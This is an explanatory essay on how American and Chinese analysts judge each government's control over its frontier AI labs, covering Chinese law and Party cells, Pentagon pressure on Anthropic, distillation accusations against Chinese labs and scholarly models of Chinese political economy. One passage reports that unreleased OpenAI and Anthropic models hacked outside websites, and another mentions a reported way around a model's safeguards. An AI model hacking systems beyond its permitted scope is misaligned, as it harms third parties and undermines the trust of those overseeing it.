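# How American and Chinese analysts judge each other's control over AI companies

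## What it means for a government to control its AI companies

Most of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, are in the United States and China, and nearly all of them are private. When officials of the two countries discuss making AI safer or slowing it down, they are therefore discussing work done mostly outside government. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Any more ambitious agreement would depend on how far each government controls its own labs, which the other cannot easily check.

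*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), with approval and monitoring required for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would forbid runs of a size that labs in both countries have already completed. If the American and Chinese governments signed it, people in each country would ask whether the other government could really make its companies leave their chips idle.

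The AI companies would not be parties to the deal. Vazquez explains in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* that, with few exceptions, international law regulates companies only indirectly, by requiring states to make and enforce rules for them. Each side would therefore get a promise of industry restraint from the other government, meaning that companies under that government's jurisdiction will limit, delay or report some AI work. The value of this promise depends on what the government is able and willing to make its companies do.

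### The companies and the states around them

The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China's five prominent start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu) compete with models from big technology platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei. None of the five began as a state company, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings by the data firm WireScreen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* goes further and calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated.

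China is often called a party-state because the Communist Party leads the government and has organisations inside companies. Several of its state bodies are involved in AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from the companies that build the underlying models. The National Development and Reform Commission plans and coordinates investment. The ministries of state security and public security handle intelligence and cybercrime. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. Other Commerce officials administer export controls. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) are customers of the labs and also assess how dangerous their models are.

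Asia Society finds that in both Beijing and Washington, the knowledge needed to evaluate a frontier model and the authority over it mostly sit in different government bodies. It calls this weakness the expertise-authority gap. The gap is a reason to be suspicious of any claim that treats "Beijing" or "Washington" as a single body in control.

### Stopping, directing and seeing

The word "control" is used for three different abilities. A government may be able to stop a company from doing something, to see what it is doing inside its labs, or to direct it to do what the state wants, such as serve the military. To honour the ban on large training runs, a government would need to be able to stop its companies and see what they are doing, but not direct them. Yet much of the argument between the two countries is about the power to direct.

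Washington's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how far the three can diverge. In February the Pentagon tried to direct the company, which had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai write that the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on military use, or it might label the company a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from much commercial business. The Pentagon imposed the label, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Punishing a company for refusing is a weaker form of control than getting it to do the work, though a heavy enough punishment can make it comply.

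The government had more success in stopping a company from offering its models. In the summer it used export controls to take Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and its public version, Fable, off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But officials relied on a company to tell them about the problem that prompted the restriction on Fable. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that Amazon's cloud business, which hosted the model, told them about a possible way around its safeguards.

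Then, in July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had hacked outside websites. As far as the public record shows, the companies reported these incidents themselves and decided when to pause and resume training. The government had just pulled a finished product from the market, but it relied on the companies' own accounts of what happened before release.

That gap matters a great deal for the imagined ban. A release is public, so a state can wait until a company tries to release a model and then block it. A training run happens inside a data centre, where officials may not know about it, and they cannot stop a run they don't know about.

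Governments can set up systems to monitor frontier AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes national and international AI institutions, lists the likely parts of such a system: approval before large training runs, reports on computing use, audits of data centres and independent tests during training. With these in place, it argues, a government could be assured that nobody is secretly training a frontier model on its territory. The United States has some of these measures, but their basis is weak. The Biden administration's 2023 order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Trump administration's June 2026 order only invites labs to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. The Cairo Review adds that several AI executives now regard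 early access as expected, even though the order does not require it.

China's control is also uneven, but in a different way. The government has formidable power to stop a particular deal. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, recalls that Beijing cancelled the $37 billion share offering of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators, and that in April 2026 regulators ordered the reversal of Meta's completed $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. But the government has struggled to end a price war among its AI companies, though it openly wants to. Thousands of firms are cutting prices and provincial governments are funding rival champions, which is much harder to control than a single transaction.

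An authoritarian state does not automatically know what its engineers are doing. Asia Society reports that Chinese companies have resisted early official efforts to inventory their data. It also finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with labs as CAISI's testers do with American ones.

### Ownership, influence and willingness

A government's shareholding in an AI company is not a reliable measure of its control. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot AI's Chinese operating company to eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund down to a district office with a tenth of a percent. Each holds its stake indirectly, through funds and partnerships, while the founder holds 51.8 percent. WireScreen warns that votes, board seats and nominee arrangements can each separate ownership from control, and a pension fund several layers up is an unlikely channel for orders. A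 state can also ban something without owning shares. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, describes both governments as reportedly considering stakes in leading AI companies, so analysts may soon be more inclined to equate shareholding with control in the American case too. The Cairo Review argues that the real contest is over who has the authority to decide whether a model is safe to release.

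Influence is harder to separate from the power to direct, because the results can look identical. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, describe Chinese companies that fit their business to the state's goals before anybody tells them to, partly because the state controls the advanced computing they need. The state thus gets much of what it wants without giving an order. This doesn't show how a company would respond to an instruction that would badly hurt it, such as a ban on its largest training runs. Companies also influence the government. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* describes pushing back against the government as part of the job for policy staff at a Chinese company. Lin notes that regulators softened their 2023 draft rules on generative AI under industry pressure.

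A government may have power over its companies but be unwilling to use it to keep a promise. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver because it lacks support at home. His main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where President Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls. The other governments worried less about Carter's honesty than about his political strength at home. American negotiators had to persuade them that domestic politics limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver what he did promise. Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before Carter kept his.

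Putnam also points out that outsiders may struggle to tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection, and that a calculating government may pass off the first as the second. This seems to me a separate problem for any deal on AI, because a government could easily blame a private lab.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, describes how China could sign a treaty and then fail to enforce it. Chinese regulators begin by applying the treaty, but labs and local officials together press them until they adjust or sidestep the rules. Even insiders would find it hard to tell whether Beijing had by then lost the power to stop the labs or only the will to use it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties on purpose and lists limited capacity among the ordinary causes of failure. This offers some reassurance about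 governments' motives, but not about whether a treaty would work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how Washington and Beijing could each detect covert violations by the other, but leaves enforcement aside. An inspector may establish that chips were used for a prohibited run, but the response would still depend on whether the government ordered the run, tolerated it or missed it.

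### Who makes the judgements

A government's actual control over its AI companies is what it can make them do, while its perceived control is what a rival government believes it can make them do. Negotiators have to base their decisions on perceived control. If they overestimate the rival's control, they may sign a deal that the rival cannot keep, and then mistake one lab's breach for a betrayal by the state. If they underestimate it, they may reject a promise that the rival would have kept.

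The analysts who form these beliefs come from government, research institutions and state media. Officials and intelligence agencies know the most, but intelligence assessments are mostly secret, so the public debate relies on people who have left government, such as Lin, a former CIA analyst. Researchers at think tanks and universities work from company filings, regulations and news reports. Chinese state media both analyse and bargain. For example, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) covers a post from Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking.

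Company executives also act as analysts, and they have money at stake. After President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this story as serving the companies that tell it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. That wording treats the Party, rather than the Chinese labs, as the competitor. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, dismisses the company's geopolitical research as lobbying. Neither Anthropic nor the newspaper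 is neutral, though that doesn't make their claims false.

### Three judgements and what they imply

Many Americans see a Chinese lab as a state agent, a company that carries out the state's aims on instruction, whoever owns it. According to Lin, who disagrees with this view, Washington reasons that Beijing has the legal means to compel its companies, so what they do reflects its policy. If that is right, China could carry out a promise of restraint almost at once, the only doubt would be whether it wanted to, and Beijing would be responsible for every breach by a lab. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the administration chose to lead its side of the AI talks, said in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", without distinguishing Chinese companies from the Chinese government.

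One Chinese judgement is that the American government cannot control its AI labs. A commentary on China-US Focus describes a "capital-first" approach that lets a few companies, and sometimes individuals, set the direction of the technology. On this view, even a sincere American promise could be worth nothing, because the president who made it could not hold the labs to it. That would explain why Yuyuantantian wanted Washington to prove, before any substantive talks, that its rules bind American companies.

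Other Chinese analysts see the labs as an instrument of Washington. The Cairo Review reports that they point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and to the Anthropic engineers who work inside the NSA. On this view, the American government could keep its promise, but a safety rule may be a way to hold China back. Evidence that the government controls the labs therefore makes its promise more believable but also makes the labs look more dangerous.

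The two Chinese judgements are compatible if control can mean more than one thing. Washington might be able to enlist its labs for intelligence work but unable to hold them all to a limit on training. The Yuyuantantian post has elements of both judgements. It complains that the American government has "repeatedly retreated" from guarding AI safety, and also that it wants to impose on China an order partly defined by American companies. For a Chinese official weighing an American promise of restraint, that would be the worst combination, because the American state could use the labs as weapons but could not hold them to a bargain.

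## The American argument that Chinese labs act for the state

American officials rarely spell out the whole case for treating Chinese labs as state agents, but its parts recur in testimony, committee reports and company statements. Set in order, it goes like this:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state.
2. The Communist Party has organisations inside them.
3. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies, opens civilian work to the army.
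4. Beijing has humbled large companies before.
5. Therefore, Chinese labs do what the state wants.

According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), Beijing wants to keep the technologies behind future economic and military power "under Party-state control". Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April 2026, described Chinese AI companies as "emboldened by a Chinese Communist Party desperate to usurp American leadership". In the same sentence he said that promises of fortune spurred them on, which is a different motive from obedience to the state.

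Few critics deny the four premises outright. They mostly dispute what the premises show about how a lab behaves.

### The duty to assist

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. An intelligence agency might want the user conversations an AI company holds, or help from employees who can find flaws in software.

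However, the existence of a legal duty does not show that anyone has used it. The Chinese duty also covers intelligence work, so it is poorly suited to setting a lab's research agenda or cancelling a training run. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act similarly lets the government require communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages in secret, yet few Americans conclude that Google acts for the NSA.

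Defenders of the argument answer that an American company can fight such demands. Yahoo challenged one in a secret court in 2007, though it lost, and in 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. A Chinese company has no court independent of the Party where it could try the same. The secrecy clause also means that obedience would leave little public trace, so the lack of known cases involving AI labs proves little. I think the defenders are right that a lab would struggle to refuse a request, but that is no reason to think the state ever made a particular one.

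### Party organisations

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more full Party members. Any large Chinese lab will easily have that many.

Under the same constitution, the Party committee in a state-owned enterprise discusses and decides major matters, while the Party organisation in a private company is supposed to see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and promote unity among the staff. In practice, the private-company role can amount to study sessions and volunteering. Some founders put one of their own managers in charge of the organisation, which then answers to the founder as much as to the Party.

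A Party cell with no say over products could still report to officials on what the company is doing, or pass a warning to its managers. That would help the state monitor the company more than direct it. But Chinese companies resisted early official efforts to inventory their data, as Asia Society reported, and their Party cells evidently did not overcome that resistance. Showing that a cell steers research would require more specific evidence, such as articles of association that give it a vote or a project that changed after it intervened.

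### The army's access to civilian work

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Some of the researchers had ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the defence industry or state-owned academies, and some were developing distilled models for surveillance, public security and cyber operations.

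The Chinese army's use of a company's model does not prove that the company works for the state, because the army can use a model without the company's help. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

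Those who make this argument reply that the army can ask a Chinese lab for much more than a download, including engineers' time and a model trained to its specifications. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies it considers part of China's military or contributors to military-civil fusion. But the legal test is broad, and research partnerships with China's industry ministry can count towards it, so being listed is weak evidence that the army directs a company. Even a signed contract with the army would make a lab a defence supplier, as several American labs are, but would not show that it had no choice.

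### Humbled companies

The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, closely resembles Ant Group's cancelled share offering and the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus. Days after Didi sold shares in New York in 2021, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange, and regulators fined it about $1.2 billion.

In each of these cases, officials stopped a company from doing something or punished it, which is easier than directing its research. Officials can order an app off a store without knowing how it works, but to direct a lab's research they would have to know which experiments matter, notice when engineers were deliberately working slowly, and replace any who left. Most of the people with that knowledge work at the labs.

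Perhaps officials don't need to give orders, because frightened founders work out what the state wants and do it. This is close to the proactive alignment that Nye and Sun describe. But fear is most likely to make founders obey when the state's wishes are clear and obeying requires little sacrifice. The founders now undercutting each other on price saw what happened to Jack Ma, yet Beijing still struggles to stop them.

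Beijing's record of punishing companies is stronger evidence that it could enforce a promise of industry restraint than this objection suggests. Such a promise could require companies to halt large training runs, and Beijing has repeatedly shown that it can stop companies when it can see what they are doing.

### From power to obedience

Together, the premises support the claim that the state could make a lab comply with many demands. The conclusion, that labs do what the state wants, is a claim about how labs behave, which depends on what the state wants.

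Chan (2026), testifying to the House committee, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Yet some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about trying to achieve AGI, which is odd if the labs are simply carrying out policy.

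Beijing may well be happy to let the labs pursue AGI, since better models also help factories and hospitals. But if that counts as acting for the state, so does nearly anything a successful Chinese company does, and no behaviour could count against the claim. Cases where a company's interests conflict with the state's wishes are more informative. These are mixed, since the Manus reversal supports the claim, while the price war and the resistance to data inventories count against it.

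### The distillation accusations

In 2026 the American argument gained a concrete example. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the American complaint is that Chinese labs distil American models covertly, through fake accounts and resellers, in breach of the terms of use.

The Express Tribune reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the computer-vision company SenseTime.

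| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
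| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

The September counts cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which lab distilled the most. They are also one company's counts of its own traffic.

The American government joined in with a White House memo in April that, according to Lawfare, blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024.

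The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness" and that China's AI sector had turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". As Stan (2026) pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that the government was aware of this activity, not that it directed it, and they qualified even the claim of awareness with "likely".

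News coverage lost much of this distinction. The Washington Examiner covered the April memo about foreign entities under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and Defense One covered the September advisory as *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* kept more of the distinction. It described a practice that Beijing tacitly encouraged but did not direct, though tacit encouragement is still a stronger charge than awareness. The House committee's own report, which ASIS International quoted, called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", a phrase that doesn't specify who directed it.

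China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges twice. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The day after the September advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese labs. Neither answer addressed whether the government had known what the labs were doing.

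### Knowing, allowing and ordering

"The state knew", "the state allowed it" and "the state ordered it" are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

To show that the state knew of the campaigns, an analyst would need to establish which officials learned of them and when. Anyone in Beijing who follows the news has known of the allegations since February, but that doesn't show that officials knew the allegations were true, or that they knew of the 2024 and 2025 campaigns at the time.

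Showing that the state allowed the campaigns also requires showing that officials could have stopped them and chose not to. Reasonable indirect evidence supports this, at least since the accusations became public. A government that can undo the Manus sale can presumably tell six companies to stop using fake accounts, but the Commerce Ministry defended distillation instead. Still, some of the activity was well hidden. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran its own reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent.

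Showing that the state ordered the campaigns would require evidence of an instruction, money tied to the task, or targets that make sense for the state but not for the company. Most of what Anthropic describes looks commercial. The labs mainly wanted coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks, all of which customers pay for. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu's attempt to extract hacking skills is closest to what a security ministry might commission, but a company selling a coding model would have its own reasons to want those skills.

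Some of Anthropic's findings do not fit well with the view that Chinese labs act for the state. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude while letting them believe they were using its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA, was analysing footage of a person under surveillance. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot sent Chinese military surveillance data to an American company that has engineers working inside the NSA. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with requests from engineers building a system for Chinese police.

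It seems unlikely that anyone in Beijing ordered that. These cases don't rule out state direction elsewhere, since a company could obey the state on one matter and cheat it on another. But they suggest that the state can see less of what happens inside Chinese labs than the American argument assumes.

International lawyers draw a similar line. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for a private group's conduct if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Merely knowing about the conduct does not make the state responsible. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as normal industry practice, which does not amount to adopting it as the state's own conduct.

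The differences also matter for a promise of restraint. If Beijing ordered the campaigns, it could probably end them by withdrawing the order. If it allowed them, it could have stopped its companies but was unwilling to, which is a bad sign for any promise that would require China to give something up. If it knew about the campaigns but could not stop them, even a sincere promise might fail. The agencies' wording fits all three cases.

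### Who gains from the picture

For years, American companies have cited China when opposing regulation. Transformer reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

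Not all American worry about Chinese competitors depends on the claim that they act for the state. OpenAI went further when it commented on the Trump administration's AI plan, contrasting American AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". That phrase presents the Party as the builder of the models and leaves out the companies. OpenAI's comments mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support requests for more data centres and looser copyright rules. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

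In February Anthropic wrote that distillation lets foreign labs, "including those subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", get around export controls, and argued that this strengthened the case for restricting chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

If Chinese labs do act for the state, Beijing could hold them to a limit that also binds American labs. That would weaken the argument, made by opponents of regulation, that American rules simply hand China the lead.

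None of these interests makes the claim false. Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate distillation, but it also holds the records of who sent the requests, and its views on chip exports don't affect whether those records implicate Moonshot. Likewise, the Commerce Ministry's motive to deny the charge doesn't prove the charge true. Such motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence and to notice what an accuser doesn't claim. Anthropic has not claimed that Beijing ordered the campaigns, although proof of that would have greatly helped its case for export controls.

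## How Western scholars disagree about Beijing's leverage over AI companies

American analysts infer what Chinese labs will do from what the Chinese state can do. Scholars of Chinese politics were debating that kind of inference long before AI labs existed. They mostly accept that the state has great legal power over companies, but disagree about how officials use it. Four explanations matter most here. Much of the work comes from American universities and think tanks, though the most recent study is by two law scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore.

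### The Party moves into the firm

The explanation closest to Washington's view is "party-state capitalism", in which the Communist Party puts its own political survival ahead of economic growth. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022), in *China's Political Economy and International Backlash*, date China's shift to this model to the mid-2000s, before Xi Jinping took power. They argue that the shift led to growing mutual suspicion between China and several rich countries, much of it over companies.

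When the Party sees a danger, such as a financial crash or a private platform holding data on a billion people, it puts its own people and money into the companies involved. During the stock market crash of 2015, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares in about three months and ended up holding stock in roughly half of all listed companies. In 2021 a fund co-managed by the internet regulator bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and of the social network Weibo. Each of these "golden shares", small holdings with special rights, came with a board seat. Private companies also took on work for the state. During the pandemic, apps run by Alibaba's payments affiliate and Tencent displayed the health codes that people needed to enter shops and offices.

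Blanchette (2020), in *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."*, describes the result as an ecosystem rather than a formal network. His best example is the Greek port of Piraeus. After the state-owned shipping group COSCO built up a majority stake there, Huawei won the contract to replace the port's computer network, two Chinese state banks obtained licences to open branches in Greece, and China's State Grid bought into the Greek power grid operator. China can benefit from all of this even if nobody planned it all. Blanchette also writes that some companies have aims that conflict with Beijing's, and that outsiders can hardly tell where the Party's influence ends and a company's autonomy begins.

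That last point makes the theory hard to test, because a lab's obedience can be explained as Party control and its independence as Party tolerance. A fair test needs a matter that the Party itself treats as a security threat. If a large company defied the Party on such a matter for years without being punished, that would count against the theory. Chinese companies' resistance to data inventories comes closest among the AI cases, but it is a minor dispute. The Party evidently cannot always get its way, even with people it supposedly commands. Outside AI, for example, trials of a tax on homes have failed several times, although the state needs the revenue, because developers, local governments and officials with property to hide all stood to lose.

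### Bargaining below the top

In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published *Policy Making in China*, a study of how officials decided on energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam. Brødsgaard identifies the book as the source of "fragmented authoritarianism", the idea that a strong party-state holds together a bureaucracy that keeps fragmenting.

Authority is fragmented because a ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. A project that touches several ministries and provinces therefore needs all of them to agree, and each can delay it or ask for something in return. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) develops this model and discusses its limits. An important limit for AI is that authority is fragmented only below the very top, where a few leaders can still settle a dispute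 if they give it their attention. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, found that the rules had stayed much the same while more people and groups had become involved in policymaking, including journalists, campaign groups and officials from the edges of the system.

Chinese agencies compete for control of AI policy. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, point out that the order in which agencies sign a regulation affects their budgets and their officials' careers. When China issued its rules on generative AI in 2023, the Cyberspace Administration signed first, but the National Development and Reform Commission, whose main concern is growth, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. A company that dislikes one regulator's draft can seek support from another.

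Scholars disagree about whether fragmented authoritarianism still describes China under Xi. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) tests the model on military-civil fusion, one of Xi's signature policies. MERICS's *Party-state capitalism under Xi* describes him as better able than any earlier leader to put the Party's ideas into practice. The strongest evidence against fragmentation may be China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring. The industry was worth tens of billions of dollars and supplied cities with jobs and taxes, yet local officials carried out the ban within months.

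A defender of the theory can reply that the top leaders took up the issue of tutoring personally and cannot do so for every policy. That is reasonable, but it limits the theory to policies that top leaders don't take up personally. Evidence that ministries and provinces had evenly enforced a costly policy without constant pressure from Xi would damage the theory more.

### Control that tightens and loosens

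Both explanations treat Beijing's leverage as fairly steady. Singer and Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that it changes with the leadership's confidence. China's leaders give companies room to catch up when they think the country is behind in technology, and reassert control when they feel strong. An economic boom also makes them more likely to tighten control, because the economy can better withstand a crackdown. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

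The "Go-Go Era" began with a 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. China's leaders believed the country was catching up, so they spent heavily and regulated little, while cities competed to attract companies by offering subsidies and research parks. Chinese companies' share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 to 48 percent in one year.

By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the global market for facial recognition, and many in the Chinese Communist Party thought the country had largely caught up. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. During this period, called the "Crackdown Era", the state halted Ant Group's share offering, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

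Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese leaders discovered that China was behind, beginning what Singer and Sheehan call the "Catch-Up Era". China's economic growth fell to about 3 percent that year, and by June 2023 youth unemployment was above 20 percent. The Cyberspace Administration at first carried on as before. Its draft rules of April 2023 required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Regulators softened the draft in July, after scholars objected publicly and Baidu and others lobbied quietly.

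The "Crossroads Era" started in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence. But the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which made Beijing's next move unusually hard to predict. Early signs pointed towards control, with new rules on labelling AI-generated content and instructions to leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

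The history they give suggests that technological confidence matters more than economic growth in how tightly Beijing controls AI companies. In the Go-Go Era the economy grew about 6.5 percent a year, and Beijing still regulated lightly because it thought China was behind. If confidence matters most, control should have tightened after DeepSeek's success despite the weak economy. Beijing's April 2026 order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus is consistent with that, although it concerned who would own Chinese technology rather than what the technology could do.

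Nobody can measure the leadership's confidence directly, so an analyst may reason in a circle by inferring it from the crackdowns it is supposed to explain. Four periods are also few cases for testing a theory with two causes. Evidence against the theory would include lasting new restrictions just after an American breakthrough, or a relaxation when both confidence and growth were high.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why the swings tend to go too far. She argues that regulators have little reason to act while the top leadership favours growth, so problems pile up. Once the leaders change their minds, agencies rush to prove their loyalty and all enforce at once. This scares investors, and the leaders retreat. In March 2022, after technology shares collapsed, a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised to end the crackdown on platforms soon. Zhang's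 account combines the cycle with fragmentation, because rivalry among the agencies makes them overreact to a change of policy.

### Companies the state needs

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that the state and private companies bargain with each other. The state needs private companies because they are better than state-owned ones at developing AI, and the companies need the state's money, permits and contracts. Cheng and Lim think the "state-driven" picture, in which private companies are simply the government's instruments, is partly true but leaves out this bargaining. They analyze these exchanges through three roles that the state plays.

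When the Chinese state invests in AI companies, it usually gets a say in decisions but not control. Its average stake in fifteen companies that the science ministry named as "AI national champions" was about 6 percent. The state-owned operator China Mobile holds a minority stake in the speech-recognition company iFlytek and nominates a director to a committee that advises on research priorities, but iFlytek's managers run its daily business.

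The state often regulates companies by paying them to do what it wants. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year to support developing and training AI models. Local governments also relax the rules. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, and one hit a pedestrian that year. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 but received the national aviation regulator's approval only in 2023.

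Cheng and Lim disagree with earlier research most sharply over the state's role as a customer. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues had found that companies innovated more after winning public security contracts, and credited this largely to the government data that came with the work. Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts. One required Yitu, a facial recognition company, to give a railway police bureau the source code it had written for the job, keep no copies, and return and delete all the data. They think the money and technical demands of such contracts explain the innovation better. If so, Beijing has a weaker hold over the companies than many people assume, because it cannot threaten to cut off data that they do not get to keep.

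However, contracts show only what a company promised, and Cheng and Lim accept that secret arrangements may exist. Their fifteen champions, named between 2017 and 2019, include Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and Tencent, but none of the five start-ups that now compete with them. Beijing itself wanted driverless taxis and delivery drones, and a city moving ahead of national policy is quite different from a company defying it.

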